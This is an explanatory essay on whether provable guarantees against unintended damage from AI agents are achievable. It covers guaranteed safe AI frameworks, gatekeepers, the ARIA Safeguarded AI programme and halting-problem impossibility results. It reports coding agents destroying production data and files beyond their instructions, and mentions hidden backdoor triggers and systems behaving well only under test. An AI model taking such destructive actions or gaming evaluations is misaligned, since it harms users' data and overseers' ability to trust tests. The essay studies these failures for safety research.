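# Provable guarantees against unintended damage from machine learning systems on open-ended tasks

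## What a guarantee against unintended damage would have to say

Machine learning systems now edit files, run commands, send messages and spend money on their users' behalf, and they sometimes do serious harm that nobody asked for. A guarantee against such damage is a statement about a system's behaviour that follows from stated assumptions, either in every case or with a stated probability. Engineers already produce such guarantees for some aircraft controllers and medical devices. Researchers disagree about whether this is possible for a system that learned its behaviour from data and works on tasks without fixed limits. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) argues that developers of sufficiently dangerous systems should have to supply guarantees, and that testing alone cannot provide them. Google DeepMind's safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety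 and Security* (2025), relies on layers of training, monitoring and access control. It describes the field as "currently far from" certifying a finished model by analysing how it works.

### Accidents and misuse

The field's use of the word "accident" goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), which applied it to "unintended and harmful behavior" that emerges when people design a machine learning system badly. In one of its examples, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective covered only the box. The broken vase is a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could ruin many other things in the room, and Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list and penalise them all.

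Unintended damage, or an accident, is harm that neither the system's developer nor its user wanted. In misuse, somebody deploys the system in order to do harm. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) also separates the two by the operator's intent. Its taxonomy classes harm as unintentional if the operator did not seek it, even when an attacker has planted an instruction on a web page that makes an agent reading the page send its user's data to the attacker. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (Jones, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) excludes such cases by counting only harm that arises with no attacker present. The choice matters a good deal for a failure rate measured on ordinary inputs, but less for a proof that covers every input, since those inputs include planted text.

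Some authors use "accident" more narrowly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) separates accidents from misalignment, in which a system knowingly acts against its developer's intent, and Google DeepMind's plan similarly separates mistakes from misalignment. The broader 2016 meaning suits guarantees better, because a proof that a file will survive should hold whether the agent would have deleted it out of confusion or in pursuit of a goal of its own.

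### The storage agent

Suppose a company tells an AI agent, "Cut our cloud storage bill by a third." The agent is allowed to list and read files, compress them, move them to a cheaper storage tier, delete them, and edit the retention rules that automatically delete files past a certain age. The job takes about 1,000 steps, each consisting of one action and its result. That is long but plausible. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) note in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* that a coding agent's session may run to hundreds of rounds.

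Amodei and colleagues sorted accidents by where in the design process things go wrong, and the storage agent can fail at each point.

- The instruction mentions only the bill. Old backups are expensive and nobody opens them, so deleting them is the quickest way to reach the target.
- The agent could ask each file's owner before deleting anything, but asking thousands of people would cost more than the saving. It asks a handful, learns from their answers that folders named "tmp" are disposable, and deletes one in which a laboratory kept the only copy of its measurements.
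- The agent practised on accounts where a deleted file stayed recoverable for 30 days. This company has switched that feature off, so a habit that did no harm in training now destroys data. Researchers call such a difference between the situations a system was trained or tested on and those it meets in use a distribution shift.

Real cases are much like this. Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, excluding those in which the user had explicitly requested the destructive action. One agent deleted files that its user had asked it to archive. Another, told to delete only the files it had created, deleted all of the project's code. Among the reports that showed whether the victim could recover, 40 percent of the losses were partly or wholly permanent. These figures can't be used to estimate how often agents fail per job, because people tend to publish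 the bad cases.

Unintended damage can also happen fast. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 took nine seconds to wipe the production database and backups of PocketOS, a company that makes software for rental businesses. The Australian Computer Society quoted the agent as later explaining that it had tried to "fix" a mismatch in login credentials and that "you never asked me to delete anything". A model's account of its own motives is weak evidence about what caused the action. In September, Fadilpašić's *'I broke something'* (2026) reported that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At that speed, a person watching the screen has little chance of preventing the damage.

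### Learned behaviour and open-ended tasks

If the company had used an ordinary clean-up script, an engineer could have found a line in it such as "delete files that nobody has opened for 365 days". The rule might be a bad idea, but anyone who read it could work out what it would do.

A machine learning system has no such line. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains, it learns to accomplish tasks from data instead of following hand-written instructions. Its core is a neural network, which consists of layers of interconnected processing nodes. Each connection has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm goes through a vast number of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the network makes mistakes. The result is a long list of numbers from which a computer can calculate the network's output for any input. An AI agent is such a network plus the software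 that lets it plan, remember and use tools. An engineer can read every number in the network and still not know which files the agent will treat as rubbish, because no number or group of numbers has to correspond to a rule about files.

An open-ended task adds a separate difficulty because nobody can list its situations, actions and length in advance. By contrast, an engineer can describe every possible input and output of a network that reads handwritten digits, since it receives an image of fixed size, returns one of ten answers and stops. The storage agent may encounter any file an employee ever saved, and a deletion that would be harmless one day may be ruinous the next if someone else has removed the other copy.

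Better instructions help only partly. Jones and colleagues point out that an instruction would have to list every relevant constraint and expectation to be certain of matching the user's intent. They call this infeasible, and it would defeat the purpose of asking in ordinary language. The manager who wrote "cut our bill by a third" did not add "and keep the tax records" because a human colleague would have known to keep them.

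### The parts of a guarantee

Every guarantee has the form "if these assumptions hold, then this property holds". Dalrymple and colleagues' framework, guaranteed safe AI, uses three components to produce such a guarantee.

The specification is a mathematical statement of which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable. For the storage agent, it might be that no file anyone will need in the next seven years becomes unrecoverable.

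The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions change the world. It has to include what the delete command does, which files have copies elsewhere and, for the specification just given, what people will need. TechRound reported that Railway, PocketOS's cloud provider, later restored the deleted data, about 30 minutes after its engineers started on the recovery. A world model that left out the provider's own copies, which were outside the agent's view, would have classified the loss as permanent.

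The verifier is a procedure that uses the world model to check whether the system, or an individual action, satisfies the specification. If it does this with a machine-checkable proof, it is called formal verification.

Dalrymple and colleagues also put this in symbols. A policy π takes everything the agent has observed and done so far and returns probabilities for its next action. The world model m takes a state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over the agent's next observation and the world's next state. It returns a set because the modeller may not know the exact odds. The specification φ assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model. The verifier computes or estimates φ(π, m), and the guarantee holds if the result lies in a range that people have declared permissible. If φ is the probability that the storage agent destroys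 a needed file during its job, the company might require φ(π, m) ≤ 0.001.

The formula includes the world model m, so the number describes the modelled world and applies to the real one only as far as the model is accurate. Its application to the real world also depends on the rest of the trusted base, which is everything that the proof does not establish but that must be correct for the proof to mean what people think it means.

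Moon and Varshney (2026) are unusually explicit about their assumptions in *Containment Verification*. They verified a layer of software that sits between an AI agent and the outside world and passes on only permitted actions. The proof is written in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker. It still relies on the written policy, the match between the mathematical model and the running code, Dafny's verifier and compiler, and a small piece of connecting code, and it assumes that every real effect passes through the layer. It doesn't rely on the AI model, because it allows for any action the model might attempt.

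They list three ways such a system could still fail. The proof may fail, the agent may affect the world in a way the model doesn't cover, or the policy may omit something its authors cared about. Dafny detects only the failed proof. Suppose the company proves that the storage agent never issues a delete command on the finance folder. The proof would still be valid if the agent shortened a retention rule and the cloud provider's software then deleted the folder overnight.

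### Three strengths of claim

Moon and Varshney rank guarantees by which situations each covers: tested situations, situations in a stated range of inputs with stated frequencies, or all situations. For the storage agent, the three guarantees might read as follows.

1. In 3,000 trial jobs on copies of real accounts, the agent never destroyed a file that its owner still needed.
2. On jobs drawn from the same mix of accounts and instructions as the trials, the agent destroys a needed file in at most one job in 1,000.
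3. Whatever the instruction, the files and the output of the network, no action of the agent removes the last copy of a file.

Using the trial result to estimate a future failure rate requires strong assumptions. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 clean jobs in a row would be 0.999^3,000, or just under 5 percent. So the company can say with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, provided that the trials were independent and that future jobs come from the same mix. Dalrymple and colleagues give an example of the second condition failing, in which an autonomous car drives a million test miles safely, and then human drivers get used to such cars and begin to drive more aggressively around them.

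A small change in wording can take an agent outside the range of inputs on which it was tested. Jones and colleagues took harmless computer tasks, had a language model propose slight and still harmless rewordings, and refined these based on what the agent did. In operating-system tasks with Claude 4.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2025, the search led to harmful behaviour from up to 72.5 percent of its starting points. Because the search was designed to find failures, this figure does not estimate how often ordinary users would encounter one. But safe behaviour on one phrasing is evidently poor evidence of safe behaviour on similar phrasings.

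Long jobs make a bounded rate harder to achieve. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a policy that provably meets its specification relative to a world model, where the model may be wrong with probability at most ε at each step. Over n steps, the specification then holds in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. The storage agent's job takes 1,000 steps, so an error probability of one in 1,000 per step guarantees a probability of only about 37 percent for the whole job. The true probability may be much higher, but the company could not promise more. To promise 99 percent, it would need a world model with an error probability of at most about one in 100,000 per step.

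The universal claim needs no assumption about which jobs are typical, but it still covers only a specified set of actions. In Moon and Varshney's theorem, that set is every action that can pass through the verified layer, so effects that go around the layer are not covered. Claim 3 also concerns a different property from claims 1 and 2. It is about last copies, which a computer can count, rather than files that people need, which only people can judge. That makes claim 3 easier to prove, though it would also stop the agent from deleting rubbish that exists only once. Claims can therefore be ranked by strength only when they are about the same property. A bound on the rate of real damage may be worth more to the company than a universal proof about a related property.

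Developers can combine claims of different strengths in a safety case, which is a structured argument based on evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

### Existence, cost and coverage

People who argue about whether guarantees are "possible" often mean different things. One question is whether a guarantee exists at all, which requires that the statement be true and follow from the assumptions. For some systems, one trivially exists. An agent without permission to delete files or change retention rules will not delete files by either means, and an agent that does nothing satisfies nearly every safety specification. Impossibility results in this area often concern undecidable questions, which no single algorithm answers correctly in every case. Such a question can still have a provable answer for a particular agent.

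A guarantee may exist and still take too much work to find. Suppose the company has 1,000 files, each of which is either needed or not. A computer could in principle check the agent against every combination and reach a definite answer, because the number of combinations is finite. But there are 2^1,000 of them, roughly a 1 followed by 301 zeros, so any usable proof has to exploit some structure that lets it cover many combinations at once. Dalrymple and colleagues conceded in 2024 that strong guarantees required a very large amount of specialist labour even for relatively simple properties of ordinary software.

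The property in the guarantee must also include the damage people care about, and making proofs easier to produce does not ensure that it does. Even if the proof about delete commands on the finance folder took no effort, the company would still lose the folder to the retention rule. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves say that specifications become harder to write as systems move into more general and open-ended settings, partly because people disagree about edge cases of "harm". One such case is whether losing an employee's half-finished draft from four years ago counts as harm. Someone has to decide that before anyone can prove that the storage agent will spare every file that matters.

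## The case for requiring and building guarantees

Several prominent researchers argue that developers of dangerous AI systems should have to define what counts as harm and prove that their systems avoid it before release, though both tasks are hard. In *Provably safe systems* (2023), Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research take the strongest position, that mathematical proof is the only path to guaranteed control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. A year later, both joined Dalrymple and colleagues, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, in making a more moderate case. This group wants guarantees for systems above some threshold of danger, wants research on testing to continue, and expects partial successes to be useful.

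### What tests leave out

A test can reveal a failure, but a clean result leaves open what would have happened on inputs that nobody tried. Dalrymple (2024), in *Safeguarded AI*, the founding thesis of a British research programme, expressed the difference in two formulas. An ordinary evaluation takes a finite set of questions Q, samples the model's answers, and clears the model if the average rate of unsafe answers is at most p. Dalrymple would prefer a statement about every starting condition C in an infinite family I:

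for every C in I, P(the system behaves unsafely | C) ≤ p

For the storage agent, Q might be the 3,000 trial jobs, and I might be every possible arrangement of files, copies and retention rules. If the trials included hardly any accounts without the 30-day recovery feature, the average over Q could look excellent even if the agent always destroyed data in those accounts. The statement about I would rule out that behavior.

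Dalrymple and colleagues add that testers can miss serious problems despite great effort. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Somebody who tampers with a model can hide a trigger in it that is cryptographically hard to detect. A system might also recognise the test environment and behave well only there, so further tests of the same kind would add little. Dalrymple and colleagues also think developers should assume that distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI will itself create unprecedented situations.

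Tegmark and Omohundro argue that these gaps become more dangerous as systems improve. They start from a theorem by the logician Kurt Gödel that any statement true in every situation a set of axioms allows can be proved from those axioms. So if a safety property can't be proved from the axioms, some situation they allow must violate it, and a powerful enough AI may well find that situation.

The logic is sound, but a failed search for a proof doesn't show that the system has a flaw, because a proof can exist and be too long for anyone to find. The violation may also be possible under the axioms but not in reality, just as a model that left out the cloud provider's copies would have wrongly implied that PocketOS's loss was permanent.

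The argument is also mainly about malicious AI and malicious users. It applies to accidents to the extent that a system searches hard for ways to reach its target. The storage agent isn't trying to harm the company, but if it considers thousands of plans and picks the cheapest, it will tend to find actions that its rules should have forbidden but didn't. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argue that a measurable proxy for harm may track real harm well in normal situations but stop doing so once a system optimises for it.

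### The burden of proof

Aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices have to pass rigorous safety certification. Dalrymple and colleagues think it plausible that some AI systems will soon be at least as safety-critical, and conclude that those systems should meet standards at least as strict. Developers would have to show that a system is safe if it exceeds some threshold of risk or capability.

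A burden of proof matters most when nobody knows how often a system causes damage. If neither the company nor anyone else can say how often the storage agent destroys needed files, the burden keeps the agent switched off until somebody produces the evidence. Otherwise, the company may run it until something goes wrong.

Dalrymple and colleagues want evidence of safety to be quantitative. Society could set a maximum yearly frequency for accidents of each size, and developers would have to state all the assumptions behind their claim that a system stays within that limit, so that regulators and the public could challenge them. They cite the history of bridge building as an example. About 25 percent of bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a deeper theoretical understanding of engineering later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

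In his talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark proposed making AGI illegal unless it comes with provable safety bounds, or at least quantitative ones. He compared this to the rule that a company can't sell a drug without figures on how many patients will suffer side effects. Tegmark and Omohundro describe how a government might enforce such a law by requiring the makers of powerful computer chips to build hardware that won't run any program without a valid proof of compliance. This extends proof-carrying code, an idea from George Necula's 1998 thesis. Such code comes with a machine-checkable proof that running it will satisfy a given specification.

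The comparison with drugs supports only part of this argument. Drug companies establish safety through clinical trials, which are statistical tests on a sample of patients. An AI developer could meet a similar standard by measuring a failure rate in trials, and Tegmark's fallback of quantitative bounds may require little more. The case for requiring proof also depends on the assumption that something will search for the untested cases. An attacker or a strongly optimising agent might do this, but a patient's body doesn't.

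### Designing systems so that proofs exist

If nobody could produce the required proofs, requiring them would amount to a ban. Critics point out that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program is safe. The usual answer is that a developer can choose to build a program that she can prove safe. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024), in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, accept the impossibility result but maintain that there is an enumerable set of provably aligned AIs, meaning that a procedure could list them one after another. The Cambridge research centre CSER argued similarly in its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) that the impossibility result it was responding to does not rule out practical work on safety.

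In the storage job, no algorithm can tell, for every possible clean-up program, whether it will ever delete the last copy of a file. But an engineer can write a program that counts the other copies before each deletion and stops if there are none. She can then prove that this program never deletes a last copy, provided nothing else removes files between the count and the deletion.

A trained neural network doesn't have such a convenient structure. Tegmark and Omohundro therefore expect that powerful systems deployed under their scheme will generally not be neural networks. They think networks excel at learning, but once a network has learned a good algorithm, ordinary code could run it just as efficiently. Tegmark's talk includes a small demonstration in which he and Ziming Liu trained a network to add binary numbers, used an automated method to extract a Python program from it, and proved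 in Dafny that the program adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data.

Tegmark calls this a toy example. People already had a short program for addition, but nobody has one for judging which of a company's files matter. Tegmark and Omohundro raise the concern that an AI may need to reach AGI level before it can turn all of its knowledge into code, which some researchers would consider too late. As an alternative, they propose that a second AI extract the knowledge by studying the first one's network.

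Dalrymple and colleagues also consider leaving the network as it is and checking its outputs. They suspect this will often be easier, since the rules of chess are much simpler than a program that plays chess well. Similarly, it may be easier to describe what the storage agent's commands do than how the agent chooses them. The agent can then remain a black box, as long as nothing it proposes takes effect without the verifier's approval.

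Both approaches rely on proofs being much easier to check than to find. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length, but a checker only has to go through one proof line by line. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for the proof language Metamath that is about 300 lines of Python. People would need to understand the checker and the specification, and could let an untrusted AI write both the program and its proof.

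In an online comment, Omohundro has stated the aim more narrowly, saying that engineers should design systems so that adversaries in a specified class provably cannot break specified safety criteria, such as keeping cryptographic keys secret. Tegmark and Omohundro grant that this is much easier than proving that a system does no harm, and argue that proofs of easily specified properties, especially in cybersecurity, would already improve safety a lot.

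### The guaranteed safe AI framework

Dalrymple and colleagues turned these ideas into a general definition. A guaranteed safe AI system comes with a quantitative guarantee produced by a specification, a world model and a verifier, which have to meet three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, ideally chosen through collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
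3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification. Where feasible, it should err on the side of allowing too many possibilities.

Condition 3 is very demanding for open-ended tasks. If the company's world model omits the software that applies retention rules overnight, the storage agent does not meet the definition, even if its proof contains no mistake.

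The system is a tuple ⟨π, m, φ, V⟩ of policy, world model, specification and verifier. The verifier V may return a range for φ(π, m) instead of an exact value. The company's limit for the storage agent is 0.001, so a range from 0.0002 to 0.0008 passes. A range from 0.0002 to 0.004 does not pass, although more computation might narrow it enough to do so.

There are many ways to supply each component, and Dalrymple and colleagues rank them by how much safety each would provide if it worked. The levels are not comparable across components.

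| Level | World model | Specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None; assumptions remain implicit in the training data and design | None | No quantitative guarantee |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | Human judges assess safety | Ad hoc tests |
| 2 | A learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested against models made by people | Natural language, interpreted by a black-box AI | A standard set of tests |
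| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | Handwritten, for limited properties that are fairly easy to formalise | Randomised tests built from templates |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound simplifications of physical laws | Logic at the top level, with neural networks representing some human concepts | Automated search for failures, guided by the system's responses |
| 5 | None; the specification must hold in all possible worlds | Parts synthesised by AI and audited by people | The same search, also using the system's internal states |
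| 6 | | Handwritten, for comprehensive properties that take great effort to formalise | Probabilistic inference that would cover every input if it ran forever |
| 7 | | Everything people might want, in all contexts | Levels 5 and 6 combined |
| 8 | | | Level 7, plus a bound on how much remains uncovered after a finite time |
| 9 | | | A sound upper bound on the probability of failure, including proofs that it is zero |
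| 10 | | | Level 9, with a proof short enough for people to read and check |

For strong guarantees, Dalrymple and colleagues require a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. A level 7 verifier would find every dangerous input for the storage agent if it ran forever, but the company would need at least level 8 to know how much was left to check after a week. For formal proofs, they consider level 9 sufficient, since people can rely on a simple checker without reading the proof themselves.

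Their definition is broader than this threshold suggests. Besides proofs and probabilistic bounds, it includes asymptotic guarantees, in which the estimated risk approaches the true risk with more computation. Bengio's proposals for bounding the probability of harm are partly asymptotic. An asymptotic guarantee with no known rate of convergence can therefore satisfy the definition without being what the same paper calls a strong guarantee. Anyone who calls a system "guaranteed safe" would need to specify the kind of guarantee.

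The top level for world models can also be misleading. A specification that holds in all possible worlds needs no assumptions about the world that could turn out to be false. But Dalrymple and colleagues point out that without a world model, one can verify only properties that relate a system's inputs to its outputs. A ban on delete commands is such a property, which is why it could not protect the finance folder.

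One system can mix levels, and Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling the engineered parts more rigorously than the people around them. The world model can contain a set of possible human behaviours without assigning them probabilities, and the verifier then has to confirm that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

### The storage agent behind a gatekeeper

A gatekeeper is a safeguard that stands between an AI system and the world and lets through only what it can verify. Suppose the company removes the storage agent's direct access to the account. The agent may read the file catalogue and propose plans, each a list of commands. The gatekeeper has access to the account and carries out a plan only after verifying it.

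The company first needs a specification. Dalrymple's 2024 thesis contains a sample that bounds harm relative to what would have happened if the AI had done nothing. Adapted to storage over the next year, it might read:

P(some file becomes unrecoverable under the plan but would have survived if the agent had done nothing) < 1 in 10,000

Unknowns such as which disks fail are the same on both sides of the comparison, so the agent isn't blamed for the loss of a file that an existing retention rule would have deleted anyway.

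The world model lists every copy of every file and describes what each command does, when the retention rules run and how often disks fail. It allows for employees doing anything their permissions let them do.

The agent first proposes to delete all backups more than a year old. The gatekeeper finds 212 files that exist only in those backups, rejects the plan and returns the list.

Next, the agent finds 10,000 large files that each have three copies on separate systems, and proposes deleting one copy of each. The gatekeeper rejects this too, because an employee who doesn't know that one copy is gone could later delete the other two. The world model allows this behaviour, so the verifier has to account for it.

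The agent then adds a step that locks the two remaining copies for a year, so that neither employees nor retention rules can delete them. The only remaining risk is disk failure. Suppose each copy has a chance of at most 1 in 100,000 of failing during the year, independently of the other. The chance of losing both copies of a given file is at most 1 in 10 billion, and the chance of losing any of the 10,000 files is at most 1 in a million. That is a hundredth of what the specification allows, so the gatekeeper carries out the plan.

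The calculation depends heavily on the losses of the two copies being independent. If both copies were in the same building, one fire could destroy both, and the chance of losing both could be almost as high as the chance of losing one. The verifier will detect this only if the world model records where the copies are.

In this example, the world model is at level 3 if experts have audited all of it. The specification is also at level 3, because it covers one limited property, and the verifier is at level 9. The agent can be any network. But the plan might save only 20 percent of the bill when the manager asked for a third, and the agent may have to ask people about files that have only one copy.

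The account may also change while the plan is running. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend monitoring the system for signs that the world model is wrong and having a trustworthy backup system that can bring everything to a safe state. The storage agent's backup could finish any half-completed file transfer and then stop. They also suggest verifying shorter stretches of work, which makes each proof easier. If the company divides the job's 1,000 steps into 20 blocks and wants to keep the total risk below 1 in 10,000, it can allow each block a risk of 1 in 200,000.

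Checking individual plans in this way is less ambitious than Dalrymple's 2024 proposal. That proposal required proving before deployment that the whole autonomous system stays within the risk limit from every starting condition in I. The storage gatekeeper needs a proof about only one plan in one account, though it needs a new proof for each plan.

### The ARIA programme

The British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, ARIA, set out to build such gatekeepers. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which now has £59 million in funding, began under David Dalrymple, first author on the 2024 framework. In his thesis for the programme, Dalrymple promised a demonstration in at least one narrow domain, such as balancing an electricity grid, where full deployment would be worth billions of pounds. An AI system with quantitative safety guarantees would have to beat existing operations on both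 performance and robustness.

Dalrymple organised the programme around three objections. The first was that nobody can formally specify real-world safety, so one part of the programme would build modelling and proof tools that experts without mathematical training could use. The second was that systems with provable bounds could not compete economically, so another part would train a controller with such bounds. Sceptics also doubted that anyone would adopt such a system, so the last part would put one into use.

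He had a political goal too. In his simplified game-theoretic model, the leading AI powers decide whether to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. An agreement to do so could become stable, meaning that no party would gain by breaking it alone, if the period of restraint lasted less than 15 years and the permitted uses yielded more than 5 percent of the value of unconstrained AI. Proofs might help because parties that distrust each other can check the same certificate. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to nuclear treaties, some of which countries could ratify largely because each side could verify the other's actions. In August 2024, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI V1.2* added ideas for international cooperation, including joint working groups and coordinated funding.

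In November 2025, ARIA cancelled a competition for £18 million shortly before applications closed. The money was meant for a non-profit organisation to develop the machine learning side of the gatekeeper workflow. In an interview for ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that each of the last four or five frontier models had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the £18 million was meant to develop would soon arrive "by default", and that he would more likely than not select none of the applicants. ARIA moved the money to the tools for modelling and proof, which it wanted to make useful for a wider range of problems, including software and hardware verification.

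ARIA then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as energy networks, and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page explains that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". The original projects were meant to demonstrate a much safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat interface. Such a demonstration would do less to reduce risk if anyone could get the same capabilities without the safeguards.

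Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, published a new thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, in May 2026. Ammann repeats that AI progress was faster than expected and adds, as a political reason for the change, that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The programme therefore concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with software that attackers can't easily break into. Ammann cites an earlier American programme in which formally verified components on real systems, including a helicopter, withstood sustained attacks by testers.

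ARIA now invites teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties, and has a separate team try to break the results. It is funding eight projects with £22 million, whose targets range from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices.

ARIA did not cite technical impossibility as a reason for cancelling its machine learning work on guarantees. But the cancellation ended its planned test of whether a learned controller with provable bounds can outperform an ordinary one. The political setback matters more for the argument that developers should be required to supply guarantees. A company can put a gatekeeper in front of its own storage agent without anyone else's agreement, while Dalrymple's plan for superhuman AI needed the leading powers to accept the same restriction.

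The new programme also depends on AI systems to do much of the formal work. Ammann assumes that they can help a great deal "without needing to be blindly trusted", but acknowledges that how much they help still depends on how aligned and reliable they are. Her open questions include whether to assume that frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

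## The case that general guarantees are impossible

A semantic property of a program depends on what the program does, not on how its code is written. One example is whether a program ever deletes a company's archive. In 1953, the mathematician Henry Rice proved that if some programs have a semantic property and others lack it, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that property. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 apply Rice's theorem, or related results by Kurt Gödel and Alan Turing, to AI. Some conclude that nobody can ever guarantee the safety of a general-purpose system.

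### A perfect checker would solve the halting problem

Suppose the storage agent is allowed to write its own clean-up programs, and the company wants a checker that reads each program before it runs. The checker should always return an answer, and it should approve exactly those programs that will never delete the archive.

For any program M and any input w, the agent could write a clean-up program with two steps:

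1. Run M on w, without giving M access to the company's files.
2. When M has finished, delete the archive.

This program deletes the archive if M finishes on w. If M runs forever, the program never reaches the second step and the archive is safe. The company could therefore use its checker to find out whether any given program finishes on any given input. That is the halting problem, and Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm solves it.

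He supposed that an algorithm H did solve it. Then somebody could write a program G that receives a program's code and uses H to predict whether that program would finish when given its own code. G then loops forever if H predicts that the program would finish, and stops if H predicts that it would run forever. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of whatever H predicts, so H is wrong about at least one program. H therefore can't exist, and neither can the company's checker. The argument covers every algorithm, so using a neural network or a faster computer makes no difference.

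The example of a program that runs an arbitrary program and then does harm comes from *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2021), the paper CSER responded to. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives a version that looks less artificial. A program checks the even numbers from 4 upward and performs a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. It is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved this famous conjecture, though searches up to 4 × 10^18 have found no counterexample. Certifying the program as safe would mean proving the conjecture, even though the program is only a few lines long.

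### No general checker, and no proof for this system

The theorem rules out a checker that can take any program as input, always reaches a verdict and is never wrong. A checker that lacks any one of these features may well exist, such as one that takes only programs of a simple form or one that sometimes returns "don't know".

A proof about one particular program is also still possible. The Goldbach program doesn't affect the earlier proof about the clean-up program that counts copies before it deletes. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends building systems from components with proved properties and combining them only in ways that preserve those properties.

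Pérez-Acle proves that any sound rulebook, meaning one that never approves an unsafe program, also fails to approve some safe program. This is a stronger result than the absence of a perfect checker. The rulebook approves a program only when it finds a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check. For every sound rulebook, he constructs a program q that searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action if it finds one. A certificate for q would make q unsafe, so a sound rulebook can't contain one. The search therefore never ends, and q is safe because it never acts, but the rulebook doesn't approve it. The program needs to be only slightly longer than the rulebook.

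So for every sound proof system, there are safe programs that it cannot prove safe. But if the rulebook is sound, the argument above is a convincing reason to believe that q is safe.

Somebody who trusts the rulebook can add q to it, but the same construction then produces another program that the longer rulebook misses. Whether the storage agent is one of the missed programs depends on how it works, so no theorem about programs in general settles the question.

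Pérez-Acle also tested 2.2 million random programs for a simple simulated machine and found that about 1.6 percent performed the forbidden action. An eight-step trial run missed 30.2 percent of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions. A 64-step run missed only two unsafe programs across all lengths, and a 128-step run missed none. He concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". However, random instructions are a poor model of what an AI agent writes, and he excluded programs whose behaviour his methods could not determine.

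### Refusing whatever lacks a proof

A gatekeeper doesn't have to classify every program correctly. It can refuse everything it fails to verify. Pérez-Acle describes this with three sets: the programs O that the gatekeeper is obliged to admit, the programs A that it does admit, and the programs P that are actually safe. It does its job if

O ⊆ A ⊆ P

so that it admits everything it must and nothing unsafe. A gatekeeper that always reaches a decision can do this exactly when some decidable set A fits between O and P. If O contains every safe program, no such set exists. If O contains only programs of a simple form, finding one can be easy.

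The verifier for eBPF, a technology for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, already admits only programs that it can prove safe. The halting argument doesn't apply to the lists of commands that the storage gatekeeper in the earlier example accepts, because they have no loops and can't contain "run M until it finishes".

The gatekeeper also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle examined every possible model of a very small machine and admitted only those that did not contain the forbidden operation. This rule accepted 71.9 percent of the safe models with three states, but only 47.3 percent of those with five. A better rule would have accepted more, since an algorithm can classify such small models exactly. The company therefore keeps paying for some storage it could safely have freed. That may be annoying, but it doesn't make the guarantee impossible.

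The wording of a requirement also affects what a gatekeeper can certify. A finite record of a program's actions can show that it made a full backup before its first deletion, but not that it will never delete the archive, because the next action might do so. Pérez-Acle recommends requirements that a finite record can confirm where a universal guarantee matters. The backup requirement is weaker in one respect, since the program could later delete the backup.

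### Finite machines and long runs

Turing's argument assumes unlimited time and memory, which no real computer has. A typical neural network performs a fixed number of simple operations, such as additions and multiplications, and then stops. Melo and colleagues point out that if its input has L bits, one could in principle run it on all 2^L inputs and check every output. Whether every output passes the check is therefore decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always gives the right answer.

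Checking the network on every possible prompt of even modest length is as hopeless as checking every combination of needed and unneeded files. Melo and colleagues therefore prefer to check each output as the network produces it and replace any unacceptable output with a harmless default. This guarantees acceptable outputs if someone can write a function that recognises them.

An agent adds loops and extra memory to the single network. Software calls the network in a loop and feeds the result of each action into the next call. The storage agent can use the company's cloud storage as memory by saving notes and reading them later. It can also write and run scripts that contain their own loops. The network still does a fixed amount of work per call, but only time and storage limit how long the whole system's computation can be.

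Melo and colleagues respond by requiring the whole system to halt, for example with a counter that stops it after a set number of steps. They stress that the number of possible states should be closer to 2^80 than to 2^1,000,000, and that decidability does not guarantee alignment.

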